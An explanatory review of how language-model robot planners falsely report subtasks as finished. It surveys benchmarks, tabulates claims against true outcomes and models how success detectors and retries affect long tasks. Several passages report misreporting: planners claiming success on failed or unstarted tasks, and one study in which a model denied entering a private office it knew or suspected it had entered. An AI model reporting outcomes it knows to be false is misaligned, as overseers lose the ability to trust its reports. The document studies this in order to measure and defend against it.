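# When language-model robot planners wrongly declare subtasks finished

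## How a robot planner decides that a subtask is finished

A robot planner is the part of a robot's software that breaks a request into smaller steps and decides when to move on to the next. In many current robots the planner is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Training on huge amounts of human writing teaches these models a lot about how everyday jobs are done, so they can plan jobs that no engineer programmed in advance. They are less reliable at telling whether a step has worked. Sometimes the planner declares a step finished when it is not, and the robot continues as if it were.

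*Large language model-based task planning for service robots* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a person tells a household robot to "put that thing on the high shelf". The planner works out that the thing is the water cup on the table and that the shelf is the top one of the bookcase. It then breaks the job into three subtasks: going to the bookcase, adjusting the robot's posture and placing the cup. A subtask is one step of a longer job, with its own intended result. In this kind of system, the planner relies on skills to move the arm. A skill is a lower-level routine or learned policy that carries out a subtask. Some skills are hand-written grasping programs, and others are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Cameras supply the view of the scene, often with the distance to each point,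 and sensors in the joints and gripper give the position of the robot's body.

Many such systems share the same basic control loop, which *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes. The planner takes the latest observations $o$ and the overall job $I$ and writes a short instruction $l$, such as "put the mug on the shelf". The VLA then chooses small movements one at a time, each based on the current camera image and the same instruction, until a termination condition $\beta(o,t)$ becomes true, where $t$ is the time step. The planner then observes again and writes the next instruction.

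The termination condition matters because a VLA has no natural stopping point. *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of simulated jobs with one to ten pick-and-place steps, separates two decisions in the handover between subtasks. The trigger determines when to stop and consider the next step, and verification determines whether the last step worked. A common trigger is the gripper opening after it has been closed for a while, which is decent evidence that an attempt has ended but doesn't show where the object is. Another is a timer, which *LADDER* sets to the median time a subtask took when a checker with access to the simulator's true state ran the handover (5.4 seconds in two of its three task suites, 16.7 seconds in the other). Roughly half of the subtasks that the robot can finish will therefore probably still be under way when the timer runs out.

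### What a completion claim can rest on

Suppose a robot has to put a mug, a bowl and a tin of tea on a shelf, with one subtask for each object. It lifts the mug to the shelf and opens its gripper, but the handle catches on a finger and the mug falls back onto the counter. If the planner then starts on the bowl because it treats the mug as placed, it has made a completion claim, whether or not it puts the claim into words. The planner can base this claim on the assumption that the command worked, a status message from the skill, its own observation of the scene, or the output of a separate success detector.

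Assuming success takes the least effort of these methods. Once the planner has sent the command to put the mug on the shelf, it counts the mug as there. Some of the systems in *LADDER* do this deliberately as a baseline, always advancing because they have no verifier. *RePlan-Bot* (2026) illustrates the same behavior in an earlier household planner, CAPEAM, which looks for a sponge in one cabinet and moves on without establishing where the sponge is. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) let general-purpose models operate a real robot arm. In one trial, the model wrote a program that stood three dominoes in a row, then wrongly declared the task complete without checking the spacing between them. Assuming success is fine if the skill almost never fails, but the claim that the subtask is finished is then only as reliable as the skill.

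Hu and colleagues tested a planner that predicts how long each instruction will take and gets control back after that time. This did worst of the three termination conditions they compared, probably because a VLA's movements vary too much from run to run for the planner to predict how long they will take. Their success detector did consistently well, but it used the simulator's internal state, which a real robot does not have.

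A status message at least comes from the component that carried out the action. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), the language model names one action at a time, a program executes it and returns a binary value for success or failure, and the model uses that value to choose the next action. How informative the value is depends on what the program tests. If "success" means that the arm reached the release point and the gripper opened, the message can be true without showing whether the mug is on the shelf. A stricter test may check that a grasped object has left its starting position, as one system in *LADDER* does using depth images. The mug would pass that test once it was lifted, even if it then fell. Bai and colleagues compared their automatic checks with 149 human-verified labels and found 97.3% agreement for grasps but only 80.0%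 for placements, the step that matters when putting a mug on a shelf.

A status message can also correctly report that an action succeeded when the subtask is unfinished. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) describes a simulated task in which a model had to clean a bar of soap and leave it in the basin of a bathtub. One model issued a valid placement call that named the whole bathtub rather than its basin, and finished with one of three goal conditions met. Similarly, in the shelf job, every skill would return "success" if the robot placed a mug safely on the wrong shelf.

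If the planner checks the scene itself, it should notice the mug on the counter, provided that a camera can see it. Often the view is poor. The robot's hand may hide the spot where the mug should be, and small errors may be hard to see. Bai and colleagues calculate that a 2 cm misalignment of a folded T-shirt covers about eight pixels in the head camera's image. On their real robot, two cameras' position estimates for the same object sometimes differed by up to 1.5 cm.

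Better cameras would not fix everything, though, because models also misinterpret the input they receive. In *RoboARCade*, Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2026) quote a model reporting that "the nut is lying flat around the peg base" in a trial where the part was never placed. In the study that includes the soap task, two models steered a simulated human body to a couch, issued a "sit" command, declared themselves seated and stopped, but neither passed the simulator's check for sitting. Most likely, the models again assumed that an attempted action had succeeded, and reported that assumption as an observation. Bai and colleagues' results also suggest this. In their simulated trials, models made most of their false claims without looking at the scene again after the last action, even though they could look at any time, so giving a planner cameras does not ensure that it bases its claims on what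 they show.

A success detector is a component separate from the planner that judges whether a subtask succeeded. In *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026), the detector is a VLM that receives the head camera's image and a completion criterion, which is a written condition for counting the subtask as done. It outputs yes or no. The system calls the detector when the state of the gripper and arm suggests a grasp or a release, and if the output is no, the VLA continues the subtask until a time limit. An advantage of this detector is that it doesn't receive the planner's long record of commands that were supposed to work. But it uses the same cameras as the planner, so neither can detect a mug hidden behind the robot's hand. It also checks only the criterion it receives, so if the criterion is "there is a mug on the shelf" and another mug was already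 there, the correct output is yes even when the robot's mug is on the counter.

### False completions and missed completions

A false completion is a claim that a subtask is complete when its intended result does not hold in the world. Sharma and colleagues count nearly the same thing as an "incorrect success claim", in which the model ends the episode or moves to the next subtask before the success criteria are met. Giving up is different, because a planner that abandons a mug and records it as not placed has reported the outcome accurately. The models that Bai and colleagues tested had separate commands for declaring completion and giving up.

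The opposite error is a missed completion, where the mug is on the shelf but the planner or detector fails to recognise that it is there. In the designs in *LADDER* that retry a subtask after a negative verdict, the robot would go back for a mug that is already in place. This wastes time, and the robot could knock the mug down and undo the finished subtask.

That last possibility complicates the definition a little, because a claim can be true when the planner makes it and become false later. Suppose the mug reaches the shelf, the planner correctly moves on, and the bowl then pushes the mug off. The planner's first claim was not a false completion. If it later announces that all three objects are on the shelf, that announcement is false, and checking each object only once, just after it was placed, would not have caught the error. *LADDER* records subtasks that were completed and later undone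 as a separate cause of failure, which seems right, since the remedy is to check again at the end rather than to improve the first check.

### A correct plan is not a completed task

Either error can occur even when the plan is good. In a planning failure, the planner chooses the wrong action, whereas in an execution failure the action is sensible but doesn't produce its intended result, as when the mug tips off the shelf.

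*Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (Sim, Da Mota Bruno and Hagiwara, 2026) gives examples of both. Given the command "Take the cola on the table and pass it to me", one version of the paper's planner sent the robot to the table, had it find and grasp the cola, and then told it to hand the cola over without first returning to the person. That plan would leave the cola at the table even if every skill worked perfectly. Such planning failures are still common in small models. On 100 generated household commands, using the paper's improved prompting method, two models that run on a laptop produced acceptable plans for 33% and 54% of the commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model that runs in the cloud, produced them for 88%.

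The authors then ran ten tasks on a Toyota Human Support Robot, a wheeled robot with one arm, in a laboratory laid out as a four-room home. Planning succeeded in all ten. The robot fully completed six. The paper describes three of the remaining four:

- In a task to fetch green tea, the vision software returned nothing for the bottle under the room's lighting, and the sequence stalled before the grasp.
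- In a task to guide a person identified by shirt colour, the person stayed in the camera's view throughout, but the software did not settle on an identification within its 30-second limit and the robot abandoned the task.
- In a task to follow a waving person, errors in the robot's estimate of its own position built up. It stopped near the goal but offset from it, and carried out the next step from a place the plan had not anticipated.

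All three are execution failures, but only the last looks like a false completion. In the other two the robot came to a halt, which is annoying for the person waiting and does not mislead the planner. In the last, the system treated "the robot is at the goal" as done and built the next step on it. (The authors class it as a navigation failure and do not study completion claims, so this reading goes beyond theirs.)

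Sim and colleagues warn that ten trials in one laboratory are too few to give reliable failure rates. Six successes in ten give a standard 95% interval of about 31% to 83% for the success rate. The trials do show that a planner can get a perfect score for its plans and still leave four tasks in ten unfinished. The researchers add that their planner cannot inspect failures of perception or localisation, and so may repeat them under the same conditions. They propose feeding such events back to the planner, so that an empty search prompts it to try another spot. This would make fuller use of a closed loop, in which observations after each action can change what the robot does next. Closed loops go back at least to Inner Monologue, an early language-model planner, and help only if the observations are correct.

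### What planners can do in late 2026

Planners and skills are becoming less distinct. Sharma and colleagues describe three kinds of system. In the first, a general model gives instructions to a VLA. In the second, it writes a program that runs the robot. In the third, it reads the camera images and commands the gripper's position itself, with no learned skill in between. This direct control has improved quickly. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), general language models ranked first and second in the company's index of robot-control ability in November 2026, ahead of every model built specifically for robots. In *LADDER*, a system in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra selects basic motions completed about 62% of tasks, compared with roughly 25% for planners that gave instructions to a VLA.

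When the model controls the arm directly, no skill reports on the mug, and the arm's controller can confirm only that the gripper went where the model sent it. Unless the builder adds a success detector, any claim that the subtask is finished depends on the model's assumption or its own view of the scene.

Perception is still a weak point. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as text and then in control of a simulated robot. The models behaved well in nearly all of the text versions, but with the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings. The scenarios were designed to bring out failures, so the results do not show how often such failures happen in everyday use. Models also did worse on real hardware in five tasks that Bai and colleagues ran both in simulation and on a real arm.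 Claude Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 80% in simulation to 39% on the real arm, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 75% to 57%.

The unevenness is easiest to see in AA-Robotics-Sim, a test described in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice episodes, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Each task has a written success condition. To pass the task of carrying a box to a shelf, the robot must leave the box resting on the target shelf with its hands away from it. Almost the same condition would work for the mug.

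The newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. In 90 episodes, the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

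Artificial Analysis grades what the robot achieved, so none of these scores measures how often a model falsely declares a subtask finished. If the dish ends up in the same place, an episode gets the same grade whether the model announced that the dish was in the rack or stopped and reported failure. False claims could have occurred in all 39 of Astra's unsuccessful episodes or in none of them. Its 61 successful episodes may include some too, since a model can wrongly declare a step finished, detect the mistake later, and still complete the job.

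## Measuring how often the planner's own report is wrong

To measure how often a planner falsely claims success, evaluators need to record what it claimed on each attempt and, independently, what was true in the world at that moment. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) recommends deciding success with a checker that has access to facts the robot's own system cannot observe. It also recommends never accepting the model's claim, or a tool's "success" message, as proof. In a simulator, the checker can read the position of every object. On a real robot, the checker can be a person who inspects the result.

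In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected both the model's success claims and a verifier's grades for 25 manipulation tasks with a simulated two-armed robot. The model receives colour images and feedback from the robot, but no depth images or object positions. It controls the arms through tool calls or short Python programs. It is instructed to call a function named "done" when the task is complete or when it cannot proceed, and to include a true-or-false success claim. The call ends the episode. A hidden verifier then grades the outcome, and the model never receives the grade.

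Each model had three attempts at each task, or 75 in all. Claude Opus 5, running in the benchmark's standard harness (the software that passes images and commands between model and robot), produced these counts:

| | Task done | Task not done |
|---|---|---|
| Model claimed success | 36 | 13 |
| Model claimed failure | 0 | 14 |
| Model made no claim | 1 | 11 |

The 13 attempts at the top right are false completions. They make up 34% of the 38 failed attempts. If we treat the planner as the judge of its own work, this is its false-acceptance rate $f$, the share of failed attempts that a judge accepts as successful. This rate is useful for comparing how often two planners report success after failing. The same 13 attempts make up 27% of the 49 success claims, which is the relevant figure for deciding whether to believe the planner's "done".

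The two figures can be far apart because the share of false claims also depends on how often the robot succeeds. Let $p$ be the robot's success rate and $a$ the true-acceptance rate, meaning the share of successful attempts that the judge accepts. Then

$$\text{share of success claims that are false} = \frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + pa}$$

Suppose a planner claims success after every success and after 30% of failures. If a skill works 90% of the time, about 3% of the planner's success claims are false. If the skill works 30% of the time, about 41% are false, although the planner is no worse at recognising failure. The share of false claims on an easy task is therefore a poor guide to the share on a hard one. The false-acceptance rate, here 30%, should vary less between tasks, but it can still change because some failures are easier to notice than others. A mug on the floor, for example, is easier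 to notice than one 2 cm out of place.

Lyu and colleagues' main comparison covers three combinations of model and harness. Two coding tools, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, serve as harnesses.

| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, standard harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 55 of 75 | 37 of 75 | 34 of 75 |
| Failures claimed as successes | 3 of 20 (15%) | 13 of 38 (34%) | 11 of 41 (27%) |
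| Success claims that were false | 3 of 57 (5%) | 13 of 49 (27%) | 11 of 41 (27%) |
| Failures with no claim | 3 of 20 (15%) | 11 of 38 (29%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Astra did better on both figures, but it failed so rarely that its false-acceptance rate is very uncertain. Standard 95% intervals are about 5% to 36% for Astra and 21% to 50% for Opus in the standard harness. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each task has one fixed scene and the three attempts at it are not really independent.

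When the models misreported an outcome, they nearly always erred towards success. Across the three combinations, they reported success on 27 of 99 failed attempts and failure on only 2 of 126 successful ones.

The comparison is complicated by attempts that ended without a claim. In all three combinations, every such attempt ended because the model ran out of tool calls or time. If we leave those attempts out, Opus claimed success on 13 of 27 failures in the standard harness and 11 of 23 in Claude Code, nearly half in each. A model can also get a low rate of false claims by never finishing. Claude Sonnet 5 made no explicit claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, so its record is almost no evidence of how well it judges its own work.

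### Four models in a simulated household

In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) ran far more attempts at each task, with a simpler robot. Their simulated home has a kitchen and a living room joined by a hallway. The robot is a seven-joint arm on a mobile base. It has no working gripper. Instead, an object attaches to the end of the arm once the arm is close enough.

The planner in this study calls a tool named Look-Around, which returns a text list of nearby objects and what each one is resting on, taken directly from the simulator. It never receives images. Other tools move the robot, grab an object or place it, and each returns a message reporting success or the reason for failure. This setup removes most of the perception problems that real robots have. For example, if a mug is in the wrong place and the robot is near it, Look-Around will list the mug's actual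 location.

To declare a task over, the planner calls End-Task and files a report that describes the task, gives its status as success or failure, and summarizes what the planner did. The researchers compared the reported status with the simulator's final state.

In the first of two tasks, the robot had to put a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard with three shelves. In the second, it had to swap the mug and the cube. It could hold only one object at a time, so it needed to find a temporary spot for one of them. The researchers ran the swap only after the first task had succeeded.

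| Model | Putting away: runs | True success | Swapping: runs | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 100% | 81 | 44.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18 | 100% | 16 | 100% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 400 | 80% | 320 | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 311 | 100% | 306 | 75.5% |

DeepSeek V3.1 claimed success in every run. It never failed the first task, so testing only that task would not have exposed any false claims. On the swap task, 75.5% of 306 runs succeeded, so about 75 of its success claims, or about 25%, were false. Its false-acceptance rate on that task was 100% because it reported every failed run as a success, and its reports therefore gave no information about whether a run had succeeded. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also claimed success in failed runs, and Shaji and colleagues conclude that both considerably overestimated their performance.

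These results suggest that false completions have causes other than poor vision. The planners could request an accurate description of the scene at any time, and the tools reported when an action had failed. The researchers saw planners recover from such failures without help, for example after trying to place an object in an occupied spot. But sometimes a planner continued as if it had recovered when it had not, and went on to fail.

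The first task also shows how much the table's results depend on the definition of success. The instruction was to put all the objects away, and many models took this literally and tried to pick up the television, which the simulator did not allow. The researchers counted a run as successful if the mug, box and cube were in the cupboard. If a planner had reported failure because the television was still out, its report would have counted as a missed completion, even though the planner had followed the wording of the instruction.

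#### Refusing a task that seems already done

Sometimes a planner declared a task finished without starting it. The researchers then invoked it again, and if it failed to start ten times, they counted the run as a failure. They noticed this particularly after the planner had completed an earlier task, as it always has at the start of the swap. It may have mistaken the earlier success for completion of the new task, though the paper does not test that explanation.

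A refusal of this kind is a false completion that comes before the first action. It should be fairly easy to find in a log, because the planner claims completion without having sent any movement commands. The claim could still be true if someone else has already put the mug on the shelf, so the right response is to check the shelf rather than reject the claim automatically.

#### Saving false reports as memories

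The robot also saves the End-Task report in an episodic memory, a store of past attempts that the planner can search for similar tasks before it begins a new one. Each memory includes the status that the planner reported. If the planner failed to swap the mug and the cube but reported success, the robot stores a failed plan as a successful one.

Shaji and colleagues compared success rates with no memories and with up to three. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.1 did slightly better with memories. Qwen3 Coder did slightly better on the first task and slightly worse on the swap. The researchers suspect that wrongly labelled memories caused the mixed results. This is plausible but doesn't fit DeepSeek very well, because it improved even though it labelled every failure as a success, which gave about a quarter of its swapping reports the wrong label. Rerunning the experiment with memories labelled from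 the simulator's true state would show whether the wrong labels were the cause. For future systems, the researchers similarly propose that a person or a separate model check each report before the robot saves it.

The memories reduced the average number of tool calls. This is good if the planner skips actions it can predict will fail, such as trying to lift the television, but bad if it skips a final look at the scene. Counting tool calls doesn't distinguish between the two.

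#### How far the results carry

The objects and the robot started in the same places in every run, so DeepSeek's 306 swaps are all attempts at the same problem. They are strong evidence that DeepSeek overclaims on that problem, but much weaker evidence of its failure rate in another kitchen.

The researchers also ran quantised versions of the two open models, which store the models' internal numbers at lower precision to save memory. Quantisation can make a model worse. They stored Qwen3 Coder at 4 bits per number and DeepSeek, which had the most extreme result, at only 2, so some of DeepSeek's overconfidence may come from quantisation.

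Claude 4 Sonnet took 30 to 150 seconds to answer each request, so the researchers ran it only 16 times on the swap, and it succeeded every time. That is a good result for its planning, but it provides no evidence about how the model reports failure. With no failures, its false-acceptance rate is undefined. Measuring it would require a task hard enough for Claude to fail, or failures caused deliberately, for example by moving the mug after the robot lets go.

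### Success reports with no progress behind them

The success rates don't show whether DeepSeek's 75 false completions were near misses or complete failures. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, recorded how far the robot had got when it made each false report. Their benchmark, VIGIL, has 1,000 episodes in simulated homes, with tasks that range from clicking on a visible object to moving things between rooms. The model sees one first-person image per step and isn't told whether its actions worked. It has to end each episode by reporting a status such as "success", "fail", "on" or "open", which a fixed rule compares with the simulator's hidden state.

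GPT-5.4 made a false report in 54.0% of all episodes, Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.6%. These percentages use all episodes as the denominator, so they are not comparable with the rates from *CodeActionBench*. GPT-5.4 both reached the goal and reported it correctly in 24.7% of episodes, less than half as often as it made a false report. Gemini did both in 56.4% of episodes, more than double its rate of false reports.

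Some of the errors occurred when there was nothing to do except look. In one group of episodes, the model only had to report whether an object was on or off, or open or closed. Gemini succeeded in 90.4% of these, GPT-5.4 in 72.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45.6%. (Episodes that ended without a report also count as failures here.)

Chen and colleagues looked at ten models in more detail and found that between 65% and 88% of each model's false success reports came at exactly zero progress, meaning the robot had not moved closer to its target or changed anything relevant to the task. In the shelf example, this is like reporting success while the robot is still standing in the middle of the kitchen, rather than after it has left the mug balanced on the edge of the shelf, where a person might also misjudge the result.

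The researchers offer two explanations. The model may have misjudged the situation, or it may use the report as a default way to leave the episode, whatever the state of the task. Their data cannot distinguish between the two. The test itself partly creates the second possibility, because a model with nothing left to try must still file a report or wait for its steps to run out. However, the model could report "fail", so the format did not force it to claim success.

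A second set of runs tested whether better information about individual actions would help. After each action, the model was told whether an object was too far away to reach and whether something blocked the robot's path. Real robots can often provide this kind of feedback. With it, Gemini's rate of reaching the goal rose by 13.9 percentage points, and its rate of false reports fell by 9.2 points. GPT-5.4's rate of false reports fell by only 3.6 points and stayed above 50%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 23 points, but its rate of correctly reported successes rose by less than one point. It mostly kept going for longer and then failed in other ways, including running out of steps without reporting anything.

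VIGIL also found many missed completions. One open model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in 399 episodes but ended 201 of them without a report, mostly because it kept walking around afterward. Such a model has few false completions but would still be a poor planner, so the whole table is worth keeping, not only the cell for false completions.

### Inventing objects to fit an instruction

One way a planner can misjudge a scene is by filling it in from the instruction. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, tested this by making the instruction and the room disagree. Each of 12 language models received a task and a text list of the objects in the scene, with the states each object could have, and had to write out the goals of the task in a formal notation. The 2,574 prompts came from two simulated household environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The researchers altered them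 in four ways:

- They added an object to the instruction that was not in the scene.
- They removed an object that the task needed.
- They replaced object names in the scene with synonyms.
- They swapped the entire scene for an unrelated one, so that nothing the task required was there.

The unrelated scene generally caused the most errors. With ordinary VirtualHome prompts, about 1% of the objects in GPT-4o's output were not in the scene. When the scene didn't match the task, this rose to 36.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 2.1% to 14.4%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from zero to 6.0%. In one example, the task was to place a book on a shelf, but the scene contained only a scanner, a table and a floor. The model still wrote a goal that put the book on the shelf. In another, the task was to pack "the books" into a carton, but the researchers had removed the books from the scene. The model invented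 two, apparently because the word was plural.

A plan could avoid invented objects and still be wrong. When asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none, one model turned on the shower instead. A skill that carried out that plan could correctly return "success" without completing the requested task, as with the mug on the wrong shelf.

HEAL tests plans without having a robot carry them out, so it does not measure false completions directly. But a subtask that involves a nonexistent book cannot be completed, so any later claim that it is finished must be false. The evidence about invented states is weaker. Invented states were much rarer (1.4% for GPT-4o with the unrelated scene), but the test only detects states that are not on the permitted list. It would miss a model describing a lamp as on when it was off, which is the more relevant mistake for a completion claim.

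The researchers also asked three of the smaller models to correct their answers. General advice to stick to the scene did little. For Llama-3-8B in the unrelated scene, it reduced the share of missing objects that appeared in the output from 66% to 59%. Naming the invented objects reduced it to 25%, but this requires a separate component that already knows what is in the room. Larger models generally invented less, and all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current planners probably do better.

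### Mistakes and reports the model knows to be false

A table of claims and outcomes does not distinguish an honest mistake from a report that the model knows or suspects to be false. Shaji and colleagues write that DeepSeek "believes" it succeeded, but they recorded the status it wrote in its report. It could have written that status because of a sincere error or a habit of ending every task with "success".

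The simulated-robot study by Bhamidipaty and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that planners sometimes make reports they know are false. In one scenario, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, despite knowing or suspecting that it had. Like a completion claim, this denial is a report by the model about what its robot did. The researchers built the scenarios to provoke failures, so 62% is not an everyday rate, but the result shows that a planner's false report need not be a perception error.

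These two kinds of error need different remedies. If the robot's hand blocks the view and the planner wrongly infers that the mug is on the shelf, moving the hand and taking another picture should help. If the planner has already inferred that the mug has probably fallen but reports success anyway, another picture adds nothing new, so a separate component that the planner cannot overrule has to judge whether the subtask is finished.

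To tell whether a false report was a mistake, a builder needs to record more than the claim and the outcome, such as the images and messages the planner received before its report and any reasoning it wrote. The report was probably a mistake if no image showed the failure, and probably not if the planner wrote that the mug seemed to have fallen and then reported success. Many cases will remain unclear, because written reasoning can leave things out and a model that reports "success" by default to end a subtask may never have judged whether the subtask succeeded.

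### Few comparisons, and fewer on real robots

Most 2026 experiments on frontier models and robots do not compare the model's claims with outcomes. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) reviews studies in which such models control robots directly, and notes that these studies grade each episode only as a success or a failure. Some count false completions as failures without reporting them separately. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 800 simulated episodes. An episode failed if Astra declared the task complete before the environment judged it a success, but also if the simulator crashed or Astra gave an unusable answer, so the failure rate alone cannot show how often Astra was wrong about being finished. The main exceptions are the studies by Lyu and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, and those by Sharma and colleagues and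 by Bai and colleagues that also count false success claims.

Evidence from real robots is mostly anecdotal. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), several models steered a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot, through an office. In one task, the robot started about 25 feet from an overturned table marked with a blue X, facing away from it, and had to walk to within a metre of it. The most common failure was stopping too early. Older models sometimes walked past the table and claimed to be getting closer while moving away.

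In another task, the robot had to complete one loop of the office hallways, and no model managed it. Sometimes a model wrongly concluded that it had turned into a corridor and walked a good distance along it, then tried to turn again or went the wrong way. This is a false completion of a single subtask on real hardware, and the model chose its next action as if the subtask had succeeded. Berman and colleagues ran few real-world trials and did not count such claims, so the example shows that the error happens but not how often.

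The corridor example also points to a gap in the better measurements. Shaji, Lyu and Chen and their colleagues each record one claim per episode, at the end. A planner doing the shelf job makes earlier completion claims about the mug and the bowl, usually by moving on rather than reporting. Its error rate for those decisions could be lower than for final reports, because each decision covers less, or higher, because nothing prompts the planner to stop and assess the result. Measuring that rate requires logging every decision to move on and the true state of the subtask at that moment.

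## Calculating what false completions do to a long task

A planner that is right about most subtasks can still be wrong about most long jobs, because a single false completion leaves the job unfinished. How often this happens depends on the probability $p$ that an attempt at a subtask succeeds, and on the true-acceptance rate $a$ and false-acceptance rate $f$ of the judge, which may be the planner itself or a separate success detector. Suppose the robot moves on when the judge accepts an attempt and retries the subtask when the judge rejects it.

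The probability that an accepted subtask is truly done is one minus the share of false success claims from the previous section:

$$q = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)f}$$

Retrying doesn't change $q$ if every retry has the same chances as the first attempt. If errors on different subtasks are also independent, all $n$ subtasks of a job are truly done with probability $q^n$. The denominator of $q$ is the probability that the judge accepts an attempt, so the robot needs $1/(pa + (1-p)f)$ attempts on average to get one acceptance. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the same results for language-model agents that retry each step until a verifier accepts it.

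Suppose $p = 0.8$ and $n = 10$. A success rate of 80% is realistic for a single step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, measured that rate for a VLA on short manipulation tasks in simulation. A planner that always claims success, as DeepSeek V3.1 did in the simulated household, has $a = f = 1$, so $q = p$. It will always report that all ten subtasks are done, and the report will be true about 11% of the time.

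### Two judges with the same balanced accuracy

A judge that sometimes rejects failures improves on this, but the size of the improvement depends on which errors it makes. Balanced accuracy, a common measure of a judge's quality, is the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, or $(a + 1 - f)/2$. Random guessing scores 0.50. The two judges below both score 0.77 (the section on using a general vision-language model as the judge explains the figure's source).

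| | No check | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted ($a$) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Failures accepted ($f$) | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Accepted subtasks truly done ($q$) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| All ten subtasks done ($q^{10}$) | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Attempts per accepted subtask | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The strict judge more than doubles the chance of finishing the job properly, even though its balanced accuracy is no better. The reason is easier to see if we rewrite the formula in terms of odds:

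$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{a}{f}$$

The judge affects $q$ only through the ratio $a/f$, which is 2.35 for the lenient judge and 10 for the strict one. To finish a ten-subtask job properly 90% of the time with $p = 0.8$, a robot would need a ratio of about 24, so a judge that accepts 94% of successes could accept at most 4% of failures. If the skill worked 95% of the time, a ratio of 5 would be enough. Improving the skill may therefore be easier than finding a judge that accurate.

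With unlimited retries the strict judge does better, but it needs about 20 attempts to get through ten subtasks, compared with 12 for the lenient judge, and real robots can't retry forever. If the robot abandons the job after three rejected attempts at the same subtask, the chance of finishing with everything done falls to 19% with the strict judge and only to 35% with the lenient one. With a limit of four attempts, the two are nearly equal (39% and 36%), and with five the strict judge is clearly ahead again (55% and 36%). The choice of judge should therefore depend on how many retries the robot can make.

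The visual verifier in *LADDER* has some of the weaknesses of both judges. Over 23,145 calls, it was right 88.6% of the time when it declared a subtask done, but it recognised only 61.8% of completed subtasks. If each accepted subtask in a ten-subtask job had an independent 88.6% chance of being done, the whole job would be done about 30% of the time. When the verifier missed a completion, the robot kept working on the finished subtask. In one of the benchmark's three suites, this used up so much of the budget that robots never started 4.4% of the subtasks.

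### Errors that repeat

The calculation so far assumes that each attempt and each verdict is independent of the others. In practice, a judge that misses a particular failure once will probably miss it again.

Suppose we ask the lenient judge twice about each attempt and accept only if both answers are yes. If the two answers were independent, $f$ would fall from 0.40 to 0.16 and the chance of finishing the ten-subtask job properly would rise from 36% to 64%. But suppose 40% of failures always look like successes to this judge, perhaps because the robot's hand hides the mug, and it always rejects the other 60%. Asking twice then catches no additional failures and rejects some additional successes, so the chance of finishing properly falls slightly, to 34%.

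*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses this problem for language models by giving each case its own false-acceptance rate instead of using one rate for the whole verifier. Some errors pass nearly every time, and extra checks can't remove them. Adding verifiers from the same family doesn't help if they all miss the same errors. For a robot, a second camera angle would probably help more than a second check of the same image.

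The skill's failures can also repeat, which does more damage. If one subtask in ten is impossible for the robot, perhaps because a mug's handle always catches on the gripper, and the robot succeeds in 89% of attempts at the others, the average success rate is still 80%. But if the robot keeps retrying an impossible subtask, a judge with any chance of accepting a failure will eventually accept one, so every impossible subtask ends as a false completion. The chance of finishing ten subtasks properly drops from 78% to 31% with the strict judge, and from 36% to 21% with the lenient one.

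Even a perfect judge couldn't raise this above 35%, the chance that none of the ten subtasks is impossible. But a better judge can help the robot detect that it is stuck. With a limit of three attempts, the strict judge rejects all three failures at an impossible subtask 83% of the time, and the robot can then ask for help. The lenient judge rejects all three 22% of the time.

### Retries that do damage

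Retrying can't fix some failures, even when the judge detects them, such as when the mug falls and breaks. If one failed attempt in ten does permanent damage of this kind, the chance of completing the ten-subtask job falls from 78% to 54% with the strict judge, but only from 36% to 32% with the lenient one. The drop is larger with the strict judge because it triggers more attempts, many of them at subtasks the robot had already finished, and every attempt is another chance to break something.

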